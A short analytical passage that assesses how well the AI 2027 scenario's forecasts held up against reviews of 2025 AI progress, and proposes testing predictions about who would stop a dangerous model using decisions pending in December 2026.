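Forecasts offer a stricter test because they are fixed in advance. The AI Futures Project's review found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress partly because of government intervention, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. These reviews mainly assess how fast AI is improving, and a scenario can be right about that but wrong about who would stop a dangerous model.

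To test that, forecasters would have to name the pivotal actors before a decision and predict what each would do. Several suitable decisions were pending in early December 2026, including whether the European Commission would open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whether either company would release the models its own staff feared, and whether Washington and Beijing would extend their truce beyond 10 January.
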